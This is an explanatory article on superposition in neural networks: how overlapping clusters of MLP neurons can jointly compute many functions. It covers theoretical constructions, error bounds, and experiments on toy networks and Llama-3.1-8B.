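# Superposition of neurons in trained networks: how overlapping clusters of neurons carry out a shared computation

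## Neurons, features and clusters

A neural network computes with many small arithmetic units called neurons, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, therefore have to find out afterwards which neurons carry out which computation. A one-to-one match is rare. A computation often runs across a group of neurons, and these groups can overlap because a neuron often takes part in several computations.

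Here, "superposition of neurons" means only that two or more clusters, or groups of neurons, share neurons. This is not a settled term. In the research literature, "superposition" nearly always refers to features, which are properties of the input, not neurons.

### What a neuron does

Most of the networks discussed here are transformer language models. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. For each position in the text it keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries. It starts as a representation of the token at that position. Each of the model's 32 layers then takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and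 colleagues, 2023) describes the residual stream as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. A neuron in layer 2 and a neuron in layer 14 can therefore both contribute directly to the same final prediction, so a group of neurons that work together can span several layers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position by itself, and "neuron" in what follows means one hidden unit of an MLP. In a plain MLP, neuron $j$ has a vector of input weights $w_j$, a bias $b_j$ and a vector of output weights $v_j$. If $x$ is the residual vector after a normalising step, then

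$$a_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j v_j + c .$$

The input weights determine which patterns in $x$ excite the neuron. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into the activation $a_j$. The output weights are the direction that the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and $c$ is a constant. The simplest common nonlinearity, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, the MLP could only form weighted sums of its inputs. A single ReLU neuron can compute the logical AND of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. If its input weights are both 1 and its bias is −1, its activation is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

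Llama-3.1-8B has a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights, $g_j$ and $u_j$, and multiplies what they yield:

$$a_j = \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU, and its factor acts as a gate. When $g_j \cdot x$ is strongly negative, the activation is close to zero whatever the other factor is. When the gate is open, the activation can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can add its output direction on one input and subtract it on another. The model has 14,336 neurons in every layer, or 458,752 in all.

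*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the idea of a privileged basis to explain why single neurons matter, even though a direction in activation space can run diagonally across many of them. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate it, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with entirely different coordinates. The nonlinearity in an MLP breaks that symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. This creates some incentive for features to line up with neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

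### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes with, such as "the last word is plural". Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, as a property that people can understand, or as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They weakly preferred the last definition.

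A polysemantic neuron responds to several features that seem unrelated. This observation is somewhat subjective, since it depends on what the observer counts as related. Superposition is a hypothesis about how such neurons arise. Older papers tend to conflate the observation with the hypothesis. Gurnee and colleagues, for instance, describe polysemanticity as a consequence of superposition.

On the superposition hypothesis, as Elhage and colleagues state it, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost, but not quite, at right angles. Write the activation vector as $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its direction, of length one. To read feature $i$ back, take the product of $h$ with $w_i$:

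$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

Everything after $f_i$ is interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three features in a plane, their directions 120° apart, so that every pair has a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns them into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If two features are present at that value, each reads ½ instead of 1. If all three are, they cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as when none is present. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, any given pair occurs together on one in ten thousand, and a network may well tolerate an error that rare in return for the extra feature.

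Shi and colleagues use the term "superposition" only when the feature directions overlap and a single decoding procedure recovers each feature to a stated accuracy. Neurons can be polysemantic even when neither condition holds.

The simplest way for neurons to respond to several features is for the features to be orthogonal but not aligned with the neurons. If two features lie along two neurons and both are rotated by 45°, one feature produces activations of 0.71 and 0.71 on the two neurons, and the other produces −0.71 and 0.71. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so rotating back recovers both features exactly. Mixed neurons can also be useful for a computation. A natural way for a small network to multiply $x$ by $y$ is to approximate $(x+y)^2/4$ and $(x-y)^2/4$ and subtract. Testing its neurons on $x$ and $y$ separately will show that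 they respond to both, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network has enough neurons to represent them separately.

A feature may also be encoded nonlinearly, with no direction of its own. Suppose that two neurons hold the time on a clock face as the cosine and sine of the hand's angle from twelve. The cosine neuron has the same activation at two o'clock and at ten, so it appears to have two meanings, but the pair of neurons encodes one smoothly varying quantity. In a more extreme case, the computation has no separable features at all. A network could in principle memorise a table much as a hash function scrambles its keys, so that every neuron affects many entries and nothing in the activations corresponds to an intelligible property. The known constructions of this kind need implausibly precise weights, and training probably does not produce them in that form, but milder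 versions are harder to rule out.

A neuron can also come to represent more than one feature by chance. Shi and colleagues review experiments by Lecomte and colleagues on small networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights sometimes put two features on the same neuron, and pressure towards sparse activations during training then kept them there.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a real language model. They also cite a reason for caution about the observation itself. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the inputs that most activate a random direction form a coherent-looking pattern about as often as those that most activate a trained neuron.

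In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed the observation. He argued that most apparently polysemantic neurons have one central meaning with related offshoots, which he attributes to "recursive generalization" during training. His best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he now thinks it detects the pointed, V-shaped contour they share, and that in his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in the older GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds a single main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly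 comparable, as thezvi warned in *I Can See Everything*, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

Different computations can share a neuron even if it has only one meaning, so this dispute has limited bearing on the question of shared neurons. For example, a neuron that detects only pointed contours can serve both a computation that recognises cats and one that recognises cars.

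### Storing features and computing with them

The three features in a plane already existed and only had to be stored and read back. This is representational superposition. Computation in superposition requires the layer to produce more new features than it has neurons, so the functions that produce them must share neurons.

A hundred yes-or-no features form 4,950 pairs. A layer that must determine whether both features hold in each pair needs 4,950 neurons if it uses one per pair, of the kind described above with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1. With fewer neurons, each neuron has to contribute to the answers for many pairs, and each answer has to draw on many neurons. Shi and colleagues note that a code that preserves the hundred inputs does not by itself yield their pairwise combinations. Sharing neurons also adds a second source of interference, because each answer is affected by activity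 that its neurons produce for other pairs as well as by the blur in the stored inputs.

Elhage and colleagues were the first to claim that a trained network does something like this, based on a small network that computed absolute values. Computing $|f| = \text{ReLU}(f) + \text{ReLU}(-f)$ with a separate circuit takes two neurons for each feature, but their network shared neurons between features. They conjectured that the networks we see in practice are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". Mathematical constructions have since shown that sharing can work for some families of functions, though it takes more neurons than storing the features does. Whether large trained networks compute this way is an empirical question that is harder to settle.

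### Clusters and membership

A cluster is a set of neurons said to carry out one computation together. Papers also use "community", "coalition" or "circuit" for much the same thing, but differ in how they find the set and what they require of it. For some years, describing networks in terms of neurons was unfashionable because polysemanticity seemed to rule it out. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few learned directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as those learned directions, which makes it reasonable to look for neuron clusters.

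A matrix $M$ has one row for each neuron and one column for each cluster, and $M_{ik}$ is 1 if neuron $i$ belongs to cluster $k$ and 0 otherwise. For example, five neurons might carry out two computations, A and B, with neurons 1, 2 and 3 carrying out A and neurons 3, 4 and 5 carrying out B.

| Neuron | A, with overlap | B, with overlap | A, as a partition | B, as a partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
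| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a partition every row contains exactly one 1, so neuron 3 has to go somewhere, and here it has gone to A. The cost shows up as soon as someone experiments on the clusters. Remove cluster B as the partition defines it, and neuron 3 goes on doing its part of B's work. Remove cluster A, and B suffers as well, for no reason visible in the matrix. With overlapping membership the third row has two entries, and the product

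$$M^\top M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives the size of each cluster on its diagonal and the number of shared neurons off it.

Partitions are popular because they are easier to search for. Five neurons can be assigned to two labelled clusters in 32 ways if each neuron must belong to exactly one, and in 243 ways if each may belong to either or both. The gap widens quickly with more neurons and clusters. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used a partitioning algorithm. They list this as a limitation, since it can force a shared neuron into only one of the groups it belongs to. They recovered some overlap by running the algorithm at several levels of coarseness and pooling the groups.

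The example also shows why sharing neurons is a weaker condition than computation in superposition, which requires more functions than neurons. Here, five neurons carry out only two computations. Clusters may overlap because the network has too few neurons to give each computation its own, but they may equally overlap because two computations share a step.

### Ablation, attribution and KL divergence

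Ablation directly tests whether a neuron matters for an output. It replaces the neuron's activation with an uninformative value (zero, the neuron's average over many inputs, or its value on another input) and runs the rest of the network as before. If the output changes, the neuron was contributing something on that input. The choice of replacement can affect the result. For example, a neuron whose activation is nearly always around 2 carries little information about the input, but later layers may rely on its constant contribution. Setting the activation to zero may disrupt those layers, while replacing it with its average would not.

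Ablating the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time would take 458,752 runs of the model for every prompt. Attribution is the cheap substitute. It estimates a neuron's contribution as its activation times a gradient, the gradient being the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. Shilov and colleagues use

$$\left| a_j \,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial a_j} \right| ,$$

where $p(\hat y)$ is the probability of the model's preferred next token. A neuron with activation 2 and gradient 0.3 gets a score of 0.6, which means that setting it to zero should change the log-probability by about 0.6, if the rate stays constant all the way down. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all neurons at once. The rate does not in general stay constant, however, and attribution is best treated as a way to choose candidates for ablation.

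After an ablation one has two probability distributions over the next token, the original $p$ and the altered $q$, and needs a number for how far apart they are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)} ,$$

which is zero when the two are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, that the intact model gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and that after the ablation both stand at 0.5. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19. Had the ablation driven the first token down to 0.01, the result would be about 3.2. Order matters: swapping $p$ and $q$ in the first case gives 0.22.

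Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". When they set those six to zero, the median divergence from the original prediction was 4.99. When they instead kept the six, along with four neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts, and set every other MLP neuron in the same six layers to zero, the median was 0.053. If the model had originally been certain of one token, a divergence of 4.99 would mean that the token's probability fell to about 0.7%, while 0.053 would mean that it fell only to about 95%.

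## How clusters that share neurons can compute at the same time

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a layer can compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs, provided there are enough features and only a few are active on any one input. In this construction, a cluster of neurons computes each AND, rather than a single dedicated neuron, and each neuron belongs to many clusters. The clusters can all work at once because any two of them share few neurons. Each answer is also an average over its cluster, so one misleading neuron has a limited effect.

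### The AND of every pair of features

The features $b_1, \dots, b_m$ are each 0 or 1, and we assume that at most $s$ of them are 1 on any input. The layer has $d$ neurons. The input weight from each feature to each neuron is independently set to 1 with probability $p$ and to 0 otherwise. Every neuron has a bias of −1 and a ReLU, so its activation is the number of active features among those it reads, minus one, or zero if none are active. A positive activation means that at least two of the neuron's features are active, but it does not show which ones.

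To find out whether features $k$ and $\ell$ are both present, take the cluster $\Gamma(k,\ell)$ of neurons that read both, and average their activations:

$$\text{reading}_{k\ell} = \frac{1}{|\Gamma(k,\ell)|}\sum_{i \in \Gamma(k,\ell)} \text{ReLU}\Big(b_k + b_\ell - 1 + \sum_{u \neq k,\ell} c_{iu}\, b_u\Big),$$

where $c_{iu}$ is 1 if neuron $i$ reads feature $u$ and 0 if not. Without the inner sum, every neuron in the cluster would compute the AND exactly. The inner sum is the interference. It is never negative, so the reading never falls below the correct value and every error is an overestimate. The next layer can compute the average as an ordinary weighted sum.

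Suppose there are 200 features, 1,000 neurons and $p = 0.1$. There are 19,900 pairs of features, so the layer has about one neuron for every 20 ANDs. Each pair has a cluster of about ten neurons, because a neuron reads both features with probability 0.01. Each neuron reads about 20 features and belongs to about 199 clusters. These are the readings for one pair, averaged over the random draws:

| Active features | Correct value | Average reading |
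|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Both inputs and one unrelated feature | 1 | 1.1 |
| One input alone | 0 | 0 |
| One input and one unrelated feature | 0 | 0.1 |
| One input and ten unrelated features | 0 | 1 |
| Two unrelated features | 0 | 0.01 |
| Ten unrelated features | 0 | 0.35 |

The false reading of 0.1 comes from the overlap between clusters. Suppose that $k$ and an unrelated feature $u$ are active and $\ell$ is not. The cluster for $k$ and $u$, which is the ten or so neurons that read both features, correctly becomes active. About one of these neurons also reads $\ell$, so it belongs to the cluster for $k$ and $\ell$ too. One active neuron in that cluster of ten gives an average of 0.1. Two clusters whose pairs have no feature in common share only a tenth of a neuron on average, so most such clusters share none.

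When ten unrelated features are active, each neuron in the cluster responds to one of them on average. The false reading then averages 1, the same as a true reading, so the scheme works only when features are sparse, with few active at once.

Because the overlaps are small, ablating one cluster would look fairly specific, even though each of its ten neurons belongs to roughly 200 other clusters. Setting the ten neurons to zero would abolish the AND that the cluster computes, lower the readings of the 396 pairs that share a feature with that AND by about a tenth, and barely affect the other 19,503.

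These are averages, and a random draw varies around them. At this size, about one of the 19,900 pairs should have no neuron at all. On an input with two active features, 396 pairs have exactly one active member, and by a rough count, one or two of them would probably read ½ or more.

### What width and sparsity do to the error

Each unrelated active feature adds $p$ to the reading, on average, when one or both inputs are active, so $p$ should be small. But a cluster has $p^2 d$ neurons on average, so making $p$ much smaller than $1/\sqrt{d}$ leaves some pairs with no neurons. If clusters stay at ten neurons, a layer of 100,000 neurons allows $p = 0.01$, and ten unrelated features then add 0.1 instead of the earlier 1. Making the layer 100 times as wide therefore reduces the interference to a tenth. The number of features matters much less, because although more features mean more pairs that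 might be assigned a poor cluster by chance, somewhat larger clusters are enough to guard against that.

Hänni and colleagues set $p = \log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$ and prove that, for a fixed $s$ and a large enough $m$, a width of order $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to bring every reading within $\varepsilon$ of the correct value on every input with at most $s$ active features. Their bound on the error is of order $s^2 \log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$ when one input of the pair is active, and $s^3 \log^4 m/d$ when neither is. This width grows as a power of $\log m$, while the number of pairs grows as $m^2$.

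The theorem is about very large numbers of features. At 200 features and 1,000 neurons, the formula for $p$ gives about 0.9, so almost every neuron would read almost every feature. Shi and colleagues point out that $\log_2^8 m$ is about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ for a million features. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ raises that to 2.5 trillion neurons. A million features form only half a trillion pairs, so by the theorem's figure, one neuron per pair would still take fewer neurons. The real requirement may well be much lower, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

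The construction so far also assumes that each feature arrives on its own input line. In a transformer, an MLP reads the residual stream, where features may already overlap. Hänni and colleagues extend the result to that case by having each neuron read approximate feature values from the overlapping directions. The added error raises the required width to order $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives $m^{2/3}$, which its result for many layers also requires.

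### How many functions a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, also asked how many neurons are necessary. Their network must compute a list of $m'$ functions, for example $m'$ pairwise ANDs in a given order, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. In their bounds, for large $x$, $O(x)$ means at most a constant times $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ means at least a constant times $x$.

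| | Neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | $\Omega(\sqrt{m' \log m'})$ | $\Omega(m' \log m')$ bits in total |
| Sufficient | $O(\sqrt{m'}\,\log m')$ | $O(m' \log^2 m')$, of $O(1)$ bits each on average |

The lower bound on neurons means that $n$ neurons can compute at most $O(n^2/\log n)$ functions. Storing $m'$ sparse features can take as few as $O(\log m')$ neurons, so computing features takes exponentially more neurons than storing them.

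A counting argument gives the lower bound on parameters. Suppose one architecture must be able to produce the $m'$ ANDs in any order, depending on its parameters. Each of the $m'!$ orders needs its own parameter setting, since a network with fixed parameters can produce only one order. Distinguishing $m'!$ settings takes $\log_2(m'!)$ bits, which grows as $m' \log m'$. For the 19,900 pairs in the example, this is about 255,000 bits, or 32,000 parameters of eight bits each.

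Adler and Shavit largely extend the argument to networks that sometimes err. They imagine a sender who encodes a message as a choice of order and transmits only the network's parameters. The receiver runs the network on every test input and recovers the order from its outputs. The parameters must take at least as many bits as the message, because otherwise the pair could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible. If the network is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, with $\varepsilon$ below one half, the sender uses only orders that differ from one another on more than a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the inputs, so the receiver can still identify the right one. Adler and Shavit test one input for each AND in the list, the input that makes it true. On most inputs with two active features, nearly any short list of ANDs is correctly all zeros, so if they tested on all such inputs,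 a network that always output zero would score well.

None of this depends on the activation function, on how the neurons connect, or on whether anything is in superposition. Going from parameters to neurons does assume square $n \times n$ weight matrices, a constant number of bits per parameter and a fixed number of layers. Under these assumptions, $B$ bits require on the order of $\sqrt{B}$ neurons. The result is consistent with the much narrower layer of Hänni and colleagues because their count leaves out the weights that read off the answers, one vector for each pair, and those weights can hold the missing bits.

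Much of the bound's strength comes from requiring the outputs in a specified order. If the network can produce the right ANDs in any order, the bound must count sets instead of ordered lists, and the task of computing all pairs has only one set. Adler and Shavit prove weaker bounds for unordered outputs, of order $m'$ bits when errors are allowed and the list covers at most half of the possible pairs. They acknowledge that their sharper bounds may overstate the limits on such tasks. The bound also applies to an architecture that must be able to learn any function in a family, while a particular trained network computes one function, which may have a short description.

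Their upper bound comes from an explicit network with a constant number of layers, which makes no errors if at most two input features are active. The network can be extended to handle $v$ active features, but the resources it needs grow by a factor of $O(v\,2^v \log m)$. For ten active features, $v\,2^v$ is 10,240.

Hänni and colleagues assign each input a random set of neurons, and the neurons that two inputs' sets share form the cluster that computes their AND. Adler and Shavit instead assign each output its own random set of neurons and route both of its inputs there. With a bias of −1, those neurons are active only when both inputs are, apart from stray activity caused by overlaps with other sets. An averaging step reads off each answer and spreads it over a new random set, and a threshold then removes the remaining noise.

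These output sets work well when each input takes part in few ANDs. An input that takes part in thousands would send its signal into thousands of sets and cause interference in all of them. Adler and Shavit therefore treat an input as heavy if it affects more than $m'^{1/4}$ outputs and light otherwise, and use separate methods for ANDs of two light inputs, two heavy inputs, and one of each. Which way of sharing neurons is more efficient depends on how often the computations reuse the same inputs.

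### Errors that pass from layer to layer

In a deep network the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so small errors can grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues put a correction layer after each computing layer, which pushes values near 0 or 1 back towards 0 or 1. With these corrections, a network with $2L$ layers and a width of order $m^{2/3}s^2$ (again ignoring logarithmic factors) can imitate a logical circuit with $L$ layers of $m$ gates each, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Heimersheim and Mendel found that small changes to the activation vectors of GPT-2 small often barely alter its output. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence of such corrections in a real model, which seems right, since many mechanisms could make a network insensitive to small changes.

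*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the work on logic gates to arbitrary small networks. It embeds $T$ small networks, each with $n$ parameters, in one large network, provided that at most $k$ of them are active on a given input. Each neuron of a small network is copied onto about $\log M$ neurons of the large one, where $M$ is the number of neurons in a layer, and the average over those copies represents the original neuron. The large network needs $kTn$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, so the number of small networks that fit depends on how many weights it has, not on how many neurons.

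The small networks interfere with each other in two ways. Together they need more residual-stream dimensions than the large network has, so each picks up some of the others' inputs. They also share neurons, so two of them may need different activations from the same neuron. Averaging over copies resolves the conflicts over shared neurons, but the picked-up inputs remain the larger problem. Bushnaq and Mendel's calculation of how this error builds up over several layers was wrong. They acknowledged this in a note added in August 2025, where they refer readers to a corrected version.

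Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, gave that correction for plain MLPs without a residual stream. The large network has $D$ neurons in each layer, the $T$ small circuits have $d$ each, and $z$ circuits are active at a time. Each circuit neuron has copies in $S$ large neurons. The layout keeps neurons of the same circuit entirely apart, since they tend to be active together, and lets neurons from two different circuits share at most one large neuron. One active circuit can then contribute at most $1/S$ of its own signal to any reading of another. The weights into layer $l$ of the large network are

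$$W^l = \sum_t E_t^l\, w_t^l\, U_t^{l-1},$$

where $U_t^{l-1}$ averages the copies to recover the activations of circuit $t$, $w_t^l$ holds the circuit's own weights, and $E_t^l$ writes the results into their copies in the next layer.

Every circuit contributes to this sum, including those that are inactive on the current input. In layer 1 the active circuits spill a little activity into the readings of inactive ones. The inactive circuits' weights are still there in layer 2. They process the spilled activity as if it were real, and some of the result ends up in neurons that the active circuits are using. The largest errors therefore do not appear until layer 2. Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate their typical sizes, up to constant factors, as

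$$\text{inactive circuits: } \sqrt{\frac{zd}{D}}, \qquad \text{active circuits from layer 2: } \sqrt{\frac{(l-1)\,z\,T\,d^2}{D^2}} .$$

The error in active circuits grows with the square root of the depth, while the error in inactive circuits stays at the same level. Suppose 25,000 circuits, each with four neurons per layer, share a large network with 10,000 neurons per layer, so that there are ten circuit neurons for every neuron in the large network. If five circuits are active and the constant factors are set to 1, the error in an active circuit is 0.04 at layer 1, 0.14 at layer 2 and 0.42 at layer 10, while the error in an inactive circuit stays near 0.045. In principle, each circuit neuron could have up to 16 copies without breaking the rule on overlaps, and each neuron in the large network would then serve about 160 circuits.

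Growth this slow depends on suppressing noise. Otherwise, the error would multiply by about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ at every layer, a factor of 3.2 in the example. To prevent this, Linsefors and Bushnaq assume that small disturbances have no effect on an inactive circuit. A large neuron used only by inactive circuits then stays below its threshold, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Noise passes only through neurons that an active circuit is using, because those neurons also have to pass the signal. The layout also has to change from layer to layer, because circuits that kept the same neighbours would pass the same errors back and forth.

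The worst case over all inputs limits the number of circuits to about $D^2/(z^2 d^2)$, up to logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of active circuits, $z$, cuts the total to about a quarter. Like Adler and Shavit's bound, this limit grows with the square of the width, $D$, while the number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with width.

A later post, *Rotations in Superposition*, tested the framework on an MLP with hand-coded weights that rotate many two-dimensional inputs. According to a comment on the post, the framework works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below 0.004, which leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough for a laptop. At that limit, a network that holds ten circuit neurons for every real one must be 2,500 times as wide as each circuit, as in the example above.

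### From a construction to a trained network

All of these results use weights that somebody chose. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent would find them instead of a simpler solution, such as computing the most useful functions accurately and ignoring the rest.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with purely random weights and no biases already makes every pairwise AND readable, which is one argument that training might have little left to do. The AND of features $k$ and $\ell$ can be read from the activity of neurons whose random weights for the two features have the same sign, minus the activity of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. When both features are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, so the first group is more active on average. When either feature is absent, the difference averages out to zero.

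If random layers make all the ANDs readable, then a common kind of evidence, being able to read an AND from a trained layer, does not show that the network learned to compute that AND or that any later layer uses it. Hänni and colleagues draw this conclusion and suggest caution about how many of the features that sparse autoencoders find are used in a model's computation.

The assumptions may not hold for language models either. The logical constructions assume that each feature is either present or absent, and they depend on few features being present at once. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. Bushnaq and Mendel likewise don't know whether real data are sparse in a way that would favor circuits of this kind, and they don't account for circuits that tend to be active together.

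The evidence from small trained networks is mixed. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) found that one network that appeared to compute in superposition owed its advantage to an accidental mixing of its inputs. The constructions mostly use sparse weights, so each neuron receives few of the inputs, whereas *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy model of the same all-pairs task.

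Linsefors expects the sparse arrangement, in which each circuit uses a small share of the neurons, to be general in deep networks, because any connection that carries signal will also carry noise. Many neurons can still be active at once. About 20% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 are active at a time, far more than in the construction, but pairs of active neurons can also cancel small disturbances. When she trained toy networks with a single computing layer, their circuits connected sparsely to the neurons only when she added noise to the inputs, to imitate what a second layer would receive. She describes the work as preliminary and thinks her training objective was probably the wrong one for encouraging superposition.

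## Evidence that trained networks share neurons between computations

Training produces shared neurons in some small networks, and researchers have worked out in detail how the sharing works in a few of them. In those cases, the researchers chose the task, so they know how many functions the network has to compute. Nobody has a list of the functions a language model computes, and the evidence that language models share neurons can be interpreted in more than one way.

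### The absolute-value network

The network that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 had to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. It had 100 inputs and 40 neurons, and computed

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(W_2 h + b).$$

Each input was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The training loss weighted errors on each feature 80% as much as errors on the one before. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons could compute the absolute values of 20 features without sharing.

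In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, each neuron served a single feature when most inputs were nonzero, and the network left out the less important features. As the researchers made the features sparser, more neurons served several features, until nearly all did, as one would expect if rarer features interfere less often.

This was good evidence that training can produce shared neurons. It was weaker evidence that a network can compute more functions than it has neurons, because the last 60 features together had only about 0.01% of the weight in the loss. The network could therefore lower its loss very little by computing them.

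### A network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons

To test methods that split a network's weights into separate mechanisms, Braun and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which every feature counts equally. Their network has 50 neurons and must compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. One neuron can compute one ReLU, so the obvious solution is to compute the ReLUs of 50 features perfectly and ignore the rest.

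The average squared error of this naive solution is easy to work out. An active feature is uniform between −1 and 1, so ignoring it costs

$$\tfrac12\int_{-1}^{1}\text{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx = \tfrac16 ,$$

and since the network ignores only half of the features, the average is 1/12, or 0.0833, per active feature. On sparse inputs the trained network did better than this. It also responded to all 100 features in much the same way, using a combination of neurons for each. Both results looked like computation in superposition.

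Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to a detail of the architecture. Braun and colleagues had placed the 100 features along random directions in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and the network added the output of its neurons to that stream. The target was $\text{ReLU}(x) + x$, on the idea that the stream would carry $x$ and the neurons would supply the ReLU. But random directions overlap slightly, so the readings contain interference. If the columns of $W_E$ are the feature directions, the stream delivers $W_E^\top W_E\,x$, which is $(I - M)x$ for some small matrix $M$. To reach the target, the neurons therefore have to produce

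$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx .$$

The entries of $M$ are typically about 0.03 in size. Each active feature has 99 of them, and the squares of these 99 errors add up to about a tenth of the square of the feature's value. The squared ReLU averages half of that square, so the mixing term is about a fifth as large as the function the network was supposed to learn.

When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. When they replaced $M$ with random numbers, the advantage returned, and it grew with their standard deviation up to about 0.03. The mixing might still have helped the network find a solution in superposition that it could then keep without the mixing. To test this, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, and its loss immediately returned to the naive level.

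The weights are consistent with this explanation. The neurons read from and write to mostly a 50-dimensional subspace determined by $M$, and the network makes little use of the other 50 dimensions. A network built by hand from $M$ alone also achieved a lower loss than the naive one, but it did not match the trained network, so part of the trained solution remains unexplained. The comparison with 0.0833 is slightly inexact, because that figure is the naive loss on unmixed targets. The original interpretation still fails, because the trained network's advantage disappears when the mixing is removed.

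### Even errors under a different loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, got the same small network to share its neurons by training it with a different measure of error, the L⁴ loss. They removed the residual stream, so $M$ was zero, and fed the 100 features directly to the 50 neurons. Each feature was active with probability 0.02, so on average two were active at a time.

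With the usual squared error, or $L^2$ loss, the network learned only half of the 100 features. With the fourth power of the error, or $L^4$ loss, it learned all of them about equally well. The standard deviation of the per-feature error divided by its mean measures how evenly the error was spread. This ratio was 0.999 under $L^2$, as expected for a network that handles half of its features perfectly and does not learn the rest. It was between 0.028 and 0.046 for the exponents 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, so the even spread is not specific to the fourth power and already appears at an exponent of 2.5.

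Their explanation is that higher powers penalise large errors more, which favours computing every feature roughly over computing half of them exactly. A short calculation shows why the change comes at an exponent of 2. When one feature is active, with value 1, the naive solution's error is 1 if that feature is in the half it doesn't compute and 0 otherwise, so the average is ½ whatever the exponent. A network that shares neurons makes a smaller error on the active feature but also makes small errors on the other 99 outputs.

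The network's responses to the 100 possible inputs of this kind form a 100 × 100 matrix. The correct matrix is the identity, but with 50 neurons and a linear readout, the network's matrix has a rank of at most 50. Its total squared error is therefore at least 50, or ½ per feature. The naive solution achieves this minimum, so under squared error, sharing neurons can at best match its error.

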